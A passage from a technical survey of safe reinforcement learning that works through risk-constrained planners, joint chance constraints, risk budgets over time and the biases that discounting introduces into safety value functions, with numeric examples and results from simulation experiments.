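Moghimi and colleagues let the designer choose the discount function and the risk measure independently. Their method covers many risk measures and any discount weights that never increase with time. In their example, an agent on a grid can move only up or right and must choose one of six targets. Each target gives either a sure payoff or one of two equally likely payoffs.

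| Target | Step at which the payoff arrives | Possible payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 or 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 70 or 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 or 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 for sure |
| 5 | 9 | 70 or 20 |
| 6 | 11 | 40 or 30 |

They combine three degrees of risk aversion with two discount functions, exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 and hyperbolic discounting with weights 1/(1 + t). Each of the six combinations leads to a different target:

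| Risk preference | Exponential discounting | Hyperbolic discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | Target 2 | Target 1 |
| ERM with β = 0.5 | Target 3 | Target 5 |
| ERM with β = 1.5 | Target 4 | Target 6 |

Changing from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target but both risk-averse agents choose a later one. Hyperbolic weights fall faster than exponential weights at first and more slowly later. Between targets 1 and 2, the weight falls by 50% with hyperbolic discounting and 36% with exponential discounting. Between targets 4 and 6, it falls by 33% with hyperbolic discounting and 59% with exponential discounting. Waiting for a late payoff with little downside is therefore more attractive under hyperbolic discounting.

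This flexibility complicates planning. The agent must track the time and its accumulated reward as well as the current state, and the exact method requires a known, finite number of steps. When the number of steps is unlimited, Moghimi and colleagues analyse an approximation that eventually switches to exponential discounting and a risk-neutral policy, much like the algorithm of Hau and colleagues.

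The two choices are also not fully separate, because the method still applies the discount before the risk measure. In the example with β = 0.5 and exponential discounting, the aversion at target 3 is 0.16. The agent values that target at 4.6 and the sure payoff of 20 at 4.2, so it takes the gamble. If it instead applied an aversion of 0.5 to the original payoffs and discounted afterwards, it would value target 3 at only 3.7 and choose the sure payoff.

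## Limiting the probability of failure itself

A designer can also discount only the reward and put an undiscounted limit on the probability of failure. Geibel posed the problem this way in 2001, but the algorithm he developed with Wysotzki could oscillate, because it searched only stationary policies. A planner that replans at every step doesn't have this restriction, so it can act differently in the same state at step 10 and step 200, depending on how much risk it may still take.

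### Planning under an undiscounted limit

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) presents an early planner of this kind. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward among policies whose probability of ever reaching a failure state is at most Δ. If no policy meets the limit, the agent seeks the highest reward among the least risky policies.

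Their algorithm, RAlph, borrows from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a search through possible moves with learned predictions. At each step, RAlph does the following:

1. It simulates possible futures and stores them in a tree, in which each node is a history of actions and states. The search favours actions that have earned a high reward so far or that it has rarely tried.
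2. At the tips of the tree, a learned predictor estimates the discounted reward still to come and the undiscounted probability of a later failure. The predictor is a table of averages from earlier runs. A run counts as 1 if it fails at any later step and as 0 otherwise.
3. It solves a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. The solution gives a probability for each available action.
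4. It draws an action from these probabilities, observes the next state, and replaces Δ with the risk that is still available.

The constraint in the linear program is

$$\sum_{h} x_h\,r_h\le\Delta,$$

where x_h is the probability of reaching tip h and r_h is the predicted risk from there, which is 1 if h is already a failure. The left side is therefore the total probability of failure under the plan.

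In the paper's example, the risk limit Δ is 0.6. A risky action earns 1 and has a 50% chance of immediate failure. If the agent survives, it is back where it started, with a predicted risk of 0.4. A cautious action earns nothing and leads to a state with a predicted risk of 0.1. The risky action has a total risk of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is over the limit. The best solution is to take the risky action with probability 5/6 and the cautious action with probability 1/6, for a total risk of exactly 0.6. A planner restricted to deterministic policies would have to take the cautious action.

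Suppose the agent takes the risky action with probability 1 and survives. The 50% chance of failure has used up 0.5 of the 0.6 limit. The remaining 0.1 applies only to the half of runs in which the agent survives, so the new limit is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In general, the planner has to start with the old limit, subtract the risk in the outcomes that did not occur, and divide by the probability of the outcome that did. The paper's pseudocode divides by an estimated risk instead, which does not give the 0.2 in the paper's own example.

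RAlph has no formal guarantee, because the predictor may be wrong. The search also stops at a fixed horizon and counts any run that gets that far as safe, so the limit applies only to the number of steps within that horizon. In a simulated random walk with a 5% limit, RAlph failed in 3.5% of runs, while RAMCP, the earlier planner it extends, failed in 23.4%.

Novotný, one of RAlph's designers, later worked on a planner that updates its risk limit more carefully. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) calls the update in RAMCP and another planner unsound, because it can lead to violations even when the search tree contains a policy that satisfies the limit. A correct update has to count the risk in outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose a drone has a 5% risk limit and a 10% chance of meeting a storm, in which even the best plan has a 30% risk of failure. The storm uses up 3 percentage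 points of the limit. The other 2 have to cover the 90% of runs with calm weather, so the limit in calm weather is about 2.2%. If the planner ignores the storm risk once the weather is calm and keeps the limit at 5%, its overall risk can reach 7.5%.

Threshold UCT estimates a Pareto curve at each node of its search tree. The curve gives the highest reward available for each level of expected cost. The planner then chooses randomly between the two options whose expected costs are closest to the limit, one below and one above. For example, if their expected costs are 2% and 8% and the limit is 5%, it chooses each with probability 1/2. Reward and cost have separate discount factors, and either can be 1. If entering a failure state has a cost of 1 and the cost discount factor is 1, the planner limits the probability of failure over its horizon.

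Discounting can also return inside the search. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, replace the table with a neural network and allow for an agent that sees its state only through noisy observations. They state their limit without discounting and train the network on undiscounted failures. But when their search combines the immediate failure probability p with the later one p′, it uses

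$$p+\delta(1-p)\,p'.$$

With δ = 1, this is the exact failure probability, provided that p′ is the probability of a later failure given survival now. δ controls how much future failures influence the search, and any value below 1 makes the result a discounted risk. If a search 10 steps deep applies δ = 0.95 at every step, a predicted risk of 20% at the bottom counts as 12% at the top.

### Survival over a stated number of steps

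A joint chance constraint over H steps limits the probability of any failure by step H. As before, let g(s) be 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. The product of these values along a run is 1 if every state is safe and 0 if even one is not, so its average is the survival probability:

$$P(\tau>H)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{H}g(s_t)\Big].$$

In a sum, 99 safe steps can make up for an unsafe one. In a product they cannot.

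The highest achievable survival probability follows from a backward recursion. Let W_k(s) be the best probability of staying safe now and for k more steps. Then

$$W_0(s)=g(s),\qquad W_k(s)=g(s)\,\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_{k-1}(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The value is 0 in an unsafe state. In a safe state, the agent picks the action with the highest average chance of surviving the remaining k − 1 steps. H rounds give the exact answer without discounting, as with a fixed policy.

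The subscript k matters because the safest action can depend on how much time is left. For the robot on the slope, walking off (a 5% risk) is safer than waiting for the crew (a 0.1% risk per step) if more than 51 steps remain. Otherwise, waiting is safer. The robot's position is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on position can't choose the safer action in both.

Predicting the risk of a fixed policy also requires knowing how many steps remain. At full speed, the machine has a 63% chance of failing if 1,000 steps remain and a 1% chance if 10 remain. A safety critic, a learned function that estimates future risk, can't output both estimates unless its input includes the number of remaining steps. Adding this input makes the problem larger, since a 1,000-step horizon turns each state into about 1,000 states.

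A policy computed for the whole horizon at once already divides the allowed risk among its actions at each state and time. An agent that replans along the way, like RAlph, has to keep track of how much of the allowed risk remains.

### Learning from complete runs

Many reinforcement learning algorithms adjust the parameters θ of a policy by small steps in the direction that improves the objective. To use them with a chance constraint, a designer needs a formula for how a small change in θ affects the survival probability. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, believe theirs was the first explicit one. For a run with a safe starting state, it is

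$$\nabla_\theta P(\tau>H)=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where G is 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise. After a completely safe run, the algorithm makes all of the actions in it more likely. After a run with any violation, it changes nothing. The usual formula for the return is different, because it credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. With a joint constraint, an early violation spoils the run whatever the agent does later.

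This is wasteful when safe runs are rare. If only one run in 100 is safe, the other 99 don't contribute to the safety update. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the rest of the run with an estimate of the probability of staying safe from the next step on. If a run is safe for 300 steps and then fails, the algorithm can still learn from the first 300. The follow-up argues that this version is less noisy, but its proof leaves out the gradient terms in the formula, and it calls the claim an intuition.

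The algorithm balances safety against reward using the Lagrangian method, with an adjustable weight on the survival probability. Assuming that the algorithm nearly optimises the policy for each weight, the paper proves that the average safety of the policies produced during training eventually meets the limit, but not that the last policy does. The experiments use a practical version that makes only one small policy change per weight.

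### Dividing a risk budget over time

Suppose a designer allows a 5% chance of failure over 1,000 steps. If the hazard h is constant, it has to satisfy

$$(1-h)^{1000}\ge0.95,$$

which gives at most 0.0051%, or about 1 in 19,500 per step. Dividing 5% by 1,000 gives almost the same answer, 0.005%.

The division works because the probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the per-step risks. If the risks add up to 0.05, the failure probability is about 4.9%, so using the sum makes the designer only slightly more cautious than necessary. The gap grows with the total. If the risks add up to 1, the upper bound is 100%, but the machine at full speed has a 63% chance of failing.

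Limiting the sum can be much too strict when violations last several steps. For the machine with a 5% chance of overheating for 20 steps, the sum is 1. To meet a limit of 0.05, the designer would have to reduce the chance of overheating to 0.25%, a twentieth of the 5% the limit was meant to allow.

Dividing the budget equally can also rule out a plan that meets the overall limit. A limit of 5% over 1,000 steps becomes 0.005% per step. The robot on the slope is then allowed neither to walk off, which has a 5% risk in a single step, nor to stand still, which has a 0.1% risk per step. Yet walking off immediately meets the overall limit. A designer should therefore let the agent use the budget unevenly across steps.

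*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* bounds the reward an agent can lose when the sum is constrained instead of the joint probability. For a 5% limit on the joint probability, the corresponding sum constraint allows an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per run, or 0.005% of the steps in a 1,000-step run. Under any policy that satisfies the joint constraint, at most 5% of steps are unsafe on average, so the reward lost cannot exceed what the agent would gain if the limit on unsafe steps rose from 0.005% to 5%. The loss is small when safety is easy to achieve but can be large when it is hard.

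The paper also compares the two kinds of constraint in simulation. In one task, a spacecraft has to land while keeping its speed below 0.9 throughout, with a target of 95% safe runs.

| Training method | Runs that never exceed the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Constraint on the sum | 89.0% |
| Joint constraint, original gradient | 93.3% |
| Joint constraint, follow-up gradient | 95.3% |

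The result for the sum is surprising, because any policy that satisfied the strict sum constraint would be safe in at least 95% of runs. Either the trained policy violated the constraint or the experiment used a looser one. In a simulated car navigation task, the method with the joint constraint was safer (99.1% against 89.4%) and had a higher return (14.6 against 7.9). In theory, the joint constraint should give a higher return but not greater safety. The comparison therefore reflects how well each algorithm trained as well as the choice of constraint.

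### Limits that start again

A limit on risk over a short period can permit a high risk over a longer one. Suppose the agent is allowed a 5% chance of failure in each 100-step period. Its chance of failure can then reach 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, over 1,000 steps, and 99.4% over 10,000 steps. To keep the risk at 5% over 1,000 steps, the designer would have to limit the risk in each 100-step period to about 0.5%.

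An agent that replans at every step can do even worse. Suppose each plan must have at most a 5% risk of failure over the next 100 steps. The agent can plan to take a 5% risk now and none afterwards, then discard the rest of that plan at the next step and take another 5% risk. If it does this at every step, each plan meets the limit when the agent makes it, but the chance of surviving 100 steps is only 0.6%.

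Tracking the remaining budget prevents this. If the agent starts with a limit Δ and survives a step with hazard h, its new limit is

$$\Delta'=\frac{\Delta-h}{1-h}.$$

An agent whose probability of failure is limited to 5% may take no further risk after one 5% gamble. If it instead spreads that 5% evenly over 1,000 steps, it still has 2.5% left after 500 steps.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a short window without a running budget. They train a safety critic to estimate how likely a simulated four-legged robot is to get through the next H steps without a failure. When the estimate is too low or would fall too quickly, a filter changes the robot's action as little as possible. Their comparison of window lengths favours H = 25 (half a second), although their list of settings gives H = 5.

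The critic makes a new prediction at every step, and nothing in the method carries past risk forward, so it cannot limit the risk of a whole mission. If the robot had a 1% chance of falling in each half-second window, its chance of falling would be 18% over 10 seconds and 70% over a minute. Ju and colleagues don't claim a mission-level limit. They designed the critic to give earlier warning than filters that look only one step ahead, and they tested it by counting successful runs.

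A stricter threshold would help only if the critic could measure very small risks. To keep the risk over ten minutes below 5%, the risk in each half-second window must stay below about 1 in 23,000. Ju and colleagues report that the critic classified about 60% of episodes correctly in tests with external pushes. Lengthening the window is also difficult, because a critic with H = 50 was harder to train and tended to perform worse than one with a moderate window.

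The critic's output is also not a calibrated probability. A failure n steps ahead has a weight of 0.95^n in training, because Ju and colleagues consider labels for distant failures less reliable. On its own, this weighting would make the critic output a 26% risk for a state with a 50% chance of failure 20 steps later. Other parts of the training raise the estimate. For instance, 80% of the examples in each batch are unsafe, however rare failures are in practice. The output is useful as a warning score, but multiplying it over successive windows would not give the probability of surviving a mission.

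### Maximising the chance of survival

Instead of setting a limit, a designer can make survival itself the objective. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff μ_t at each step as the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent maximises the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t,$$

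which is the probability of getting through all T steps. Because each factor is conditional on survival so far, the formula doesn't assume that the dangers at different steps are independent.

The usual goal in this branch of learning theory is for the average loss per step to approach zero, which isn't enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose an agent's hazard at each step is 1/√T, where T is the total number of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the hazard is only 1% per step, but survival to the end is practically impossible. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total loss in survival probability, relative to a mentor who can show it what to do, to approach zero.

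The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe has happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, which it may do in only a shrinking share of steps. Plaut and colleagues also assume "local generalization", meaning that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the loss in survival probability is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

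These assumptions alone are not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

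For example, take L = 1, a million steps and 10,000 sections. In this construction, a wrong guess adds at most a 0.005% chance of catastrophe, which is roughly the hazard per step that a 5% budget allows over 1,000 steps. But an agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it is wrong in about half of those. Its chance of surviving all million steps is at most about 1 in 77,000.

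The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by standard methods. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the candidate disagrees with the mentor. It asks for help at random times, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not taken in a similar enough situation. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the requests for help in unfamiliar situations limit the damage from each mistake.

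How well this works depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the loss in survival probability is T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of requests is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one feature and a million steps, the bounds are 0.01 and 100,000 requests. With ten features, they rise to 0.52 and about 720,000 requests, so the agent might ask for help in most steps and still be far less safe than the mentor.

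The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe eventually, the agent can match its record and still be unsafe. The comparison also uses the same sequence of situations for the agent and the mentor, so it doesn't penalise the agent for actions that lead to more dangerous situations later, even though those consequences are a central part of the risk in an MDP.

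The objective also leaves out reward, so an agent that maximized only the machine's chance of survival would retire it at once if the owner allowed retirement. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps could earn a high reward in an undiscounted MDP with irreversible actions and only one attempt.

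## Safety value functions and the direction of their error

A designer can ask whether any controller could keep the system out of the error states from its current state, as well as how likely failure is. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, addresses the first question using a safety margin ℓ(s), which is negative in error states and zero or above everywhere else. For a car heading towards a wall, the margin could be the distance to the wall. The current margin isn't enough to answer the question, because a fast car ten metres from the wall may be unable to stop.

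The value of a state is the worst safety margin on the best available path:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\ell(s_t).$$

If V is at least 0, some way of driving avoids the wall forever; otherwise, every way ends in a crash. As with the product used for joint chance constraints, safe steps can't make up for an unsafe one. In the full theory, an opponent picks disturbances such as gusts of wind, and V assumes the worst ones.

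The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst one still to come, so

$$V(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\,\max_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Like the undiscounted safety equation of Li and colleagues, this one generally has more than one solution. In 2019, Jaime Fernández Fisac and colleagues introduced a discounted version to make the update a contraction. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

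$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\big\{\ell(s),\,\max_a\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big\}.$$

The first term covers the case where the episode ends now, with probability 1 − γ, so only the present margin matters. The second covers the case where it continues, and is the right-hand side of the original equation multiplied by γ.

The discounted value is too optimistic. The present margin ℓ(s) is never smaller than the minimum it partly replaces, so without randomness the discounted value is never below the true one. Suppose a car has a margin of 1 until it crashes k steps from now, when the margin drops to −1. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is

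$$V=1-2\gamma^{k}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and a crash 100 steps away, the safety value is 0.27, so a car that is going to crash counts as safe. The sign is wrong for any crash at least 69 steps away. This threshold rises to 693 steps with γ = 0.999 and 6,932 with γ = 0.9999. It also depends on the size of the margins. If the margin at the crash is only −0.1, then with γ = 0.99 the sign is wrong for any crash at least 10 steps away.

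Designers raise γ towards 1 during training because a low γ makes early learning fast, and a high γ at the end corrects the sign of the safety value for all but very distant failures. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports that margin-based methods for reaching a target while avoiding failure need both this schedule and a warm start with an ordinary reward objective to learn stably.

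When transitions are random, raising γ doesn't help, because the equation averages over the next states. If an action leads to permanent safety at a margin of 1 with probability 0.6, and to a crash at −1 with probability 0.4, the average is 0.2, which is positive, so the state counts as safe for any γ.

### One value for reward and safety

A designer can use V as a safety filter, which overrides the agent's action when the system is about to leave the safe region. If the agent learned its task without regard to safety, it may keep pushing against the boundary, and the filter's corrections become jerky. The Lagrangian method avoids this by training for reward and safety together, but it limits only an expected cost. Rao and colleagues replace both approaches with a joint value function. Without disturbances, their equation is

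$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r,K\ell(s)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r+\mathbb{E}\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\;K\,Y(s,a)\Big\}.$$

Here r is the reward, Y(s,a) is the discounted safety value of taking action a and then following the agent's current policy, and K is a scale the designer chooses. When neither safety term is the smaller one, the right side simplifies to r plus γ times the expected next value, which is the ordinary discounted return. Otherwise, the safety value caps the return, so reward cannot compensate for a negative safety value. K has to be large because returns are often much larger than margins. If K were 1, a safe policy with a return of 60 and a margin of 1 would have a value of only about 1.

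The agent learns Q and Y at the same time. Each update is a contraction while the other quantity stays fixed, but the combination may not be, because a tiny change in Q can change the best action and therefore Y. Rao and colleagues let Y learn much faster than Q, so that Y is nearly up to date whenever Q changes. For a finite number of states, they prove two things:

- If Q is close enough to a set of values under which the agent takes only safe actions, the averaged learning process converges to that set.
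- If K is also large enough and safe policies keep a positive safety value, Q converges to the highest return that any safe policy can achieve.

The operator does not remove the discount bias. Y still comes from the 2019 equation, and the proof assumes that Y is negative for every action that may take the system out of the region where it can stay safe. Rao and colleagues explain that they cannot derive this assumption because it depends on values outside that region, and the proof provides no information about those values. Discounting can turn a negative value positive in the states outside the region.

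Suppose a risky action earns 1 per step but leads to a certain crash at step 400, while a safe one earns 0.6 per step forever. The margin is 1 before the crash and −1 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the safety value of the risky action is 0.96, so the assumption fails. With K = 1,000, the joint equation gives the risky action a value of 80 and the safe one 60, so the agent chooses the risky action. The crash in effect carries a penalty of K, but it comes so late that discounting reduces the penalty from 1,000 to 18.

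With γ = 0.999, the values are about −340 and 600, and the agent chooses the safe action. But a higher γ also requires a larger scale. The second result needs

$$K\ge\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that the safe policies reach. With both equal to 1, the minimum K rises from 101 at γ = 0.99 to 1,001 at γ = 0.999. Rao and colleagues warn that a large K can make learning numerically unstable and has to be tuned by trial and error.

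### Avoiding failure and reaching safety

The optimism comes from discounting a failure. If the discounted event is a success, the error has the opposite sign.

For the probability of avoiding failure, Li and colleagues' discounted safety value is P(τ > T), where T is the geometric horizon. This splits into runs that never fail and runs that fail only after the horizon:

$$P(\tau>T)=P(\tau=\infty)+P(T<\tau<\infty)\;\ge\;P(\tau=\infty).$$

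The second group counts as safe although it fails later, so the discounted value is too high.

For the probability of reaching a safe set, let σ be the step at which the system first arrives there, and infinity if it fails first or never arrives. The argument used earlier for γ^τ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\sigma}]=P(\sigma\le T)\;\le\;P(\sigma<\infty).$$

Runs that arrive after the horizon don't count as successes, so this value is too low.

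For example, suppose a drone needs 200 steps to reach a landing pad, has a hazard of 0.1% per step and is permanently safe once it lands. Its chance of landing is 0.999^200, or 82%. Since the drone either lands or crashes, this is also its chance of never crashing. Discounting gives two different answers:

| Discount factor γ | Discounted probability of landing safely | True probability | Discounted probability of avoiding a crash |
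|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 0.9999 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

If the owner requires a 90% chance of no crash, an algorithm that uses the last column with γ = 0.99 approves the flight, although the true chance is 82%. If the owner requires 50%, an algorithm that uses the second column rejects the flight, although 82% is well above the requirement. The first mistake can destroy the drone, while the second only keeps it on the ground.

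When the safe set is permanently safe, the true probability of never failing under any fixed policy lies between the two discounted values. The lower value can be a very loose bound even without discounting. For example, a drone that hovers safely forever never fails, but its probability of landing is 0.

### The safe-arrival value

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* relies on the pessimistic kind of value. The designer starts with a base set, which is a small region around an equilibrium. A simple controller provably keeps the system in this region forever. For a quadrotor, the base set could be a region around a stable hover. The agent then learns a backup policy that reaches the base set from as many other states as possible without passing through an error state.

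The safe-arrival value is 1 in the base set and 0 in an error state. In any other state, it is γ times the value of the next state. The dynamics are deterministic, so a run that arrives safely after N steps has value γ^N, and any other run has value 0.

Since γ^N is never 0, a state's discounted value is positive exactly when the state has some chance of safe arrival. If d(s) is the smallest number of steps in which any policy can arrive safely from s, the optimal value is γ^d(s), or 0 if no policy can arrive safely.

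In a deterministic system, the discounted value therefore loses no information. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.134 means that the system arrives after 200 steps. The undiscounted value would be 1 whether the system arrived after 10 steps or 10,000.

Discounting also keeps the agent from delaying its arrival. Without discounting, an action is optimal if safe arrival is still possible afterwards, so an agent could circle the base set forever while taking only optimal actions. With discounting, the best action always reduces the remaining distance by one step. Discounting had the opposite effect on the robot on the slope. It made the robot wait forever because the discounted event was a failure, and discounting penalizes a later failure less.

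These results hold only for exact values. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in a learned estimate can make a safe arrival after more than about 460 steps indistinguishable from no arrival.

They also depend on the system being deterministic. With random transitions, a positive value shows only some chance of safe arrival, and the agent may prefer a fast, dangerous route to a slow, safe one. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and succeeds 70% of the time, while another takes 100 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. With γ = 0.99, their discounted values are 0.63 and 0.36. Both are below the true probabilities, so neither overstates safety, but an agent that maximises the discounted value takes the route with a 30% chance of failure.

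### Correcting for late success

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the random case. The agent needs the lowest-cost policy that has at least a stated probability p of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. In one example, a warehouse vehicle must get to a loading dock without hitting a worker while using as little battery power as possible.

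A certificate is any lower bound on the probability of success. The discounted arrival probability E[γ^σ] is one such bound, and if the true probability exceeds p, the bound also exceeds p for some γ below 1. For the drone, with a required probability of 80%, γ = 0.999 is too low, but γ = 0.9999 gives a bound of 0.802, which is enough.

E[γ^σ] is hard to learn, however, because the agent gets no signal until it first reaches the target. Pan and colleagues therefore use a different value. With its sign reversed and its scale set to 1, it can be written as W, which is 1 in the target and −1 in an unsafe state. Elsewhere,

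$$W(s)=\max\big\{-c(s),\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,W(s')\big\}.$$

The designer chooses the positive number c(s), which limits how negative W can get. This number can vary with the state, such as with distance to the target, so that the agent has something to learn from before its first success. Pan and colleagues prove that whenever W is positive, the probability of success is at least W.

W can be far too low on long tasks, since a success at step σ contributes only γ^σ. To correct for this, they define the compensation factor as the average weight of a success:

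$$\varphi=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\sigma}\,\big|\,\text{success}\big].$$

The discounted arrival probability is exactly φ times the true probability of success. For the drone at γ = 0.99, φ is 0.134, and dividing 0.11 by 0.134 gives the correct 0.82. Dividing each route's discounted probability by its own φ gives 0.70 and 0.99, which puts the routes in the correct order.

But failed runs lower W below the discounted arrival probability. As long as W stays positive along the route, it equals the discounted probability of success minus the discounted probability of failure. For the drone, this is 0.110 − 0.080, or about 0.03. Dividing by φ gives 0.22, still far below the true probability of 0.82. Pan and colleagues treat W as approximately φ times the probability of success, which leaves out the failed runs. This approximation is good when failures are rare. With a hazard of 1 in 100,000 per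 step, the corrected figure is 0.992 and the true probability is 0.998.

The correction also loses the certificate, because W is a proven lower bound but W divided by an estimate of φ is not. With the lower hazard, W is 0.133, so estimating φ as 0.1 instead of 0.134 would give a "probability" of 1.3. The estimate is least reliable when successes are rare, because φ is averaged only over successful runs. Pan and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy for the corrected objective, which is weaker than proving that the policy succeeds with probability p.

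### When the value functions are learned

All of these bounds hold for exact values, but in large problems the agent learns the values with a neural network. Suppose training stops when the value of every state is within ε of what its equation requires. The largest error e in the network's values then satisfies e ≤ ε + γe, so

$$e\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With ε = 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.1 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 0.9999, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Raising γ reduces the bias from discounting but lets small learning errors accumulate over more steps. Once the error is larger than the bias, the designer cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low. For the drone, the arrival value at γ = 0.99 is so pessimistic that an error of 0.1 would still leave it far below the true 82%. At γ = 0.9999, the bias is less than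 0.02, and an upward error of that size would cancel it.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantee does not strictly hold with neural networks. In 11 simulated tasks, their agent had almost no violations, with an average cost of at most 0.03 per episode. The method also needs a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the current state. They note that a suitable margin is often hard to specify outside the laboratory. A car's distance from a wall is easy to measure, but many other kinds of harm have no obvious equivalent.

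*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* bases its safety guarantee on simulations of a backup policy rather than on learned values. At each step, the program simulates this policy over a fixed period to find which actions would still allow a safe return to the base set. It then executes the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposed. The guarantee holds for any proposed action, even from an untrained agent. When the experimenters removed this safety check from a trained quadrotor controller, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%.

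A poorly learned backup policy can return the system to the base set from fewer states, which makes the system less capable but not less safe. In the quadrotor task, the learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a hand-designed one. The designer must supply a certified base set and an accurate model of the dynamics, and the system must start in a state from which the backup policy works. If the model is wrong, the simulated return may succeed while the real one fails.

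## What simulation experiments show

In theory, a discounted risk can be far lower than the failure probability and put policies in the wrong order. Whether this matters in a given task depends on when failures happen and how accurately the agent learns. Experiments can measure both, though researchers designed most of the relevant ones to test something else.

### A grid with short episodes

Geibel and Wysotzki compared learning with discounted and undiscounted risk in a 6 × 6 grid. The 11 cells of the left column and the bottom row are error states. One goal is next to the bottom-left corner, and the other is in the top-right corner. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability 0.21 it moves in one of the three directions it did not choose. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The discount factor for reward is 0.9, and the risk limit is 0.13.

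The policy with the lowest risk stays within the limit in every cell outside the error states and has a mean value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reaches 0.46, about 4% more, but exceeds the limit in two cells, one beside each edge. The weighted algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two. The agent learned the same policy when Geibel and Wysotzki used the discounted risk instead.

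Agreement was likely because no cell is more than four moves from the nearest goal. With γ = 0.9, a failure at step 3 has a weight of 0.73, and only failures at step 7 or later lose more than half their weight.

The layout also helps. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, each move beside the left edge has a 7% chance of ending in an error state. From a cell beside that edge, three moves above the nearer goal, walking straight down to the goal has a risk of about 20% and stepping away from the edge has a risk of about 8%, counting only failures before the agent leaves that column. With discounting, the figures are 16% and 7%, so stepping away has less than half the risk on either measure.

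The robot on the slope has to choose between a small risk now and a larger risk spread over the next 300 steps. The grid has no such choice, but a bigger grid might. In a 60 × 60 grid with the same layout, some cells would be 58 moves from either goal, and a failure at step 58 would have a weight of 0.002.

The result is also only a partial test of discounted risk, because the algorithm still used the undiscounted risk to decide when to stop raising ξ. Geibel and Wysotzki report the comparison for a single set of parameters. Their tank control task does not test discounted risk, because it has no discounting.

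### Safety critics with their own discount factor

Modern algorithms often estimate safety with a neural network, which can have its own discount factor. Li and colleagues use one factor for reward and another, γ_h, for the probability of staying safe until a geometric horizon. They train two safety critics and use the lower estimate. If the estimate for a proposed action falls below 1 − δ, the agent switches to a second policy trained only to stay safe.

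The experiments use HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with a limit on its speed. In one set of tasks, the robot gets more reward the faster it runs forwards or backwards, and the speed limit is 6. In the other set, which has 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks, the robot has to match a target speed between 0 and 3. It isn't told the target and has to infer it from experience. The speed limit in this set is 1.5, so about half the targets are unsafe.

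Over three training runs, the method kept the number of unsafe steps per episode close to zero and still earned a competitive return. An agent with no safety mechanism often broke the limit. An agent that used the Lagrangian method to limit its expected cost broke it less often, but its violations stayed well above zero.

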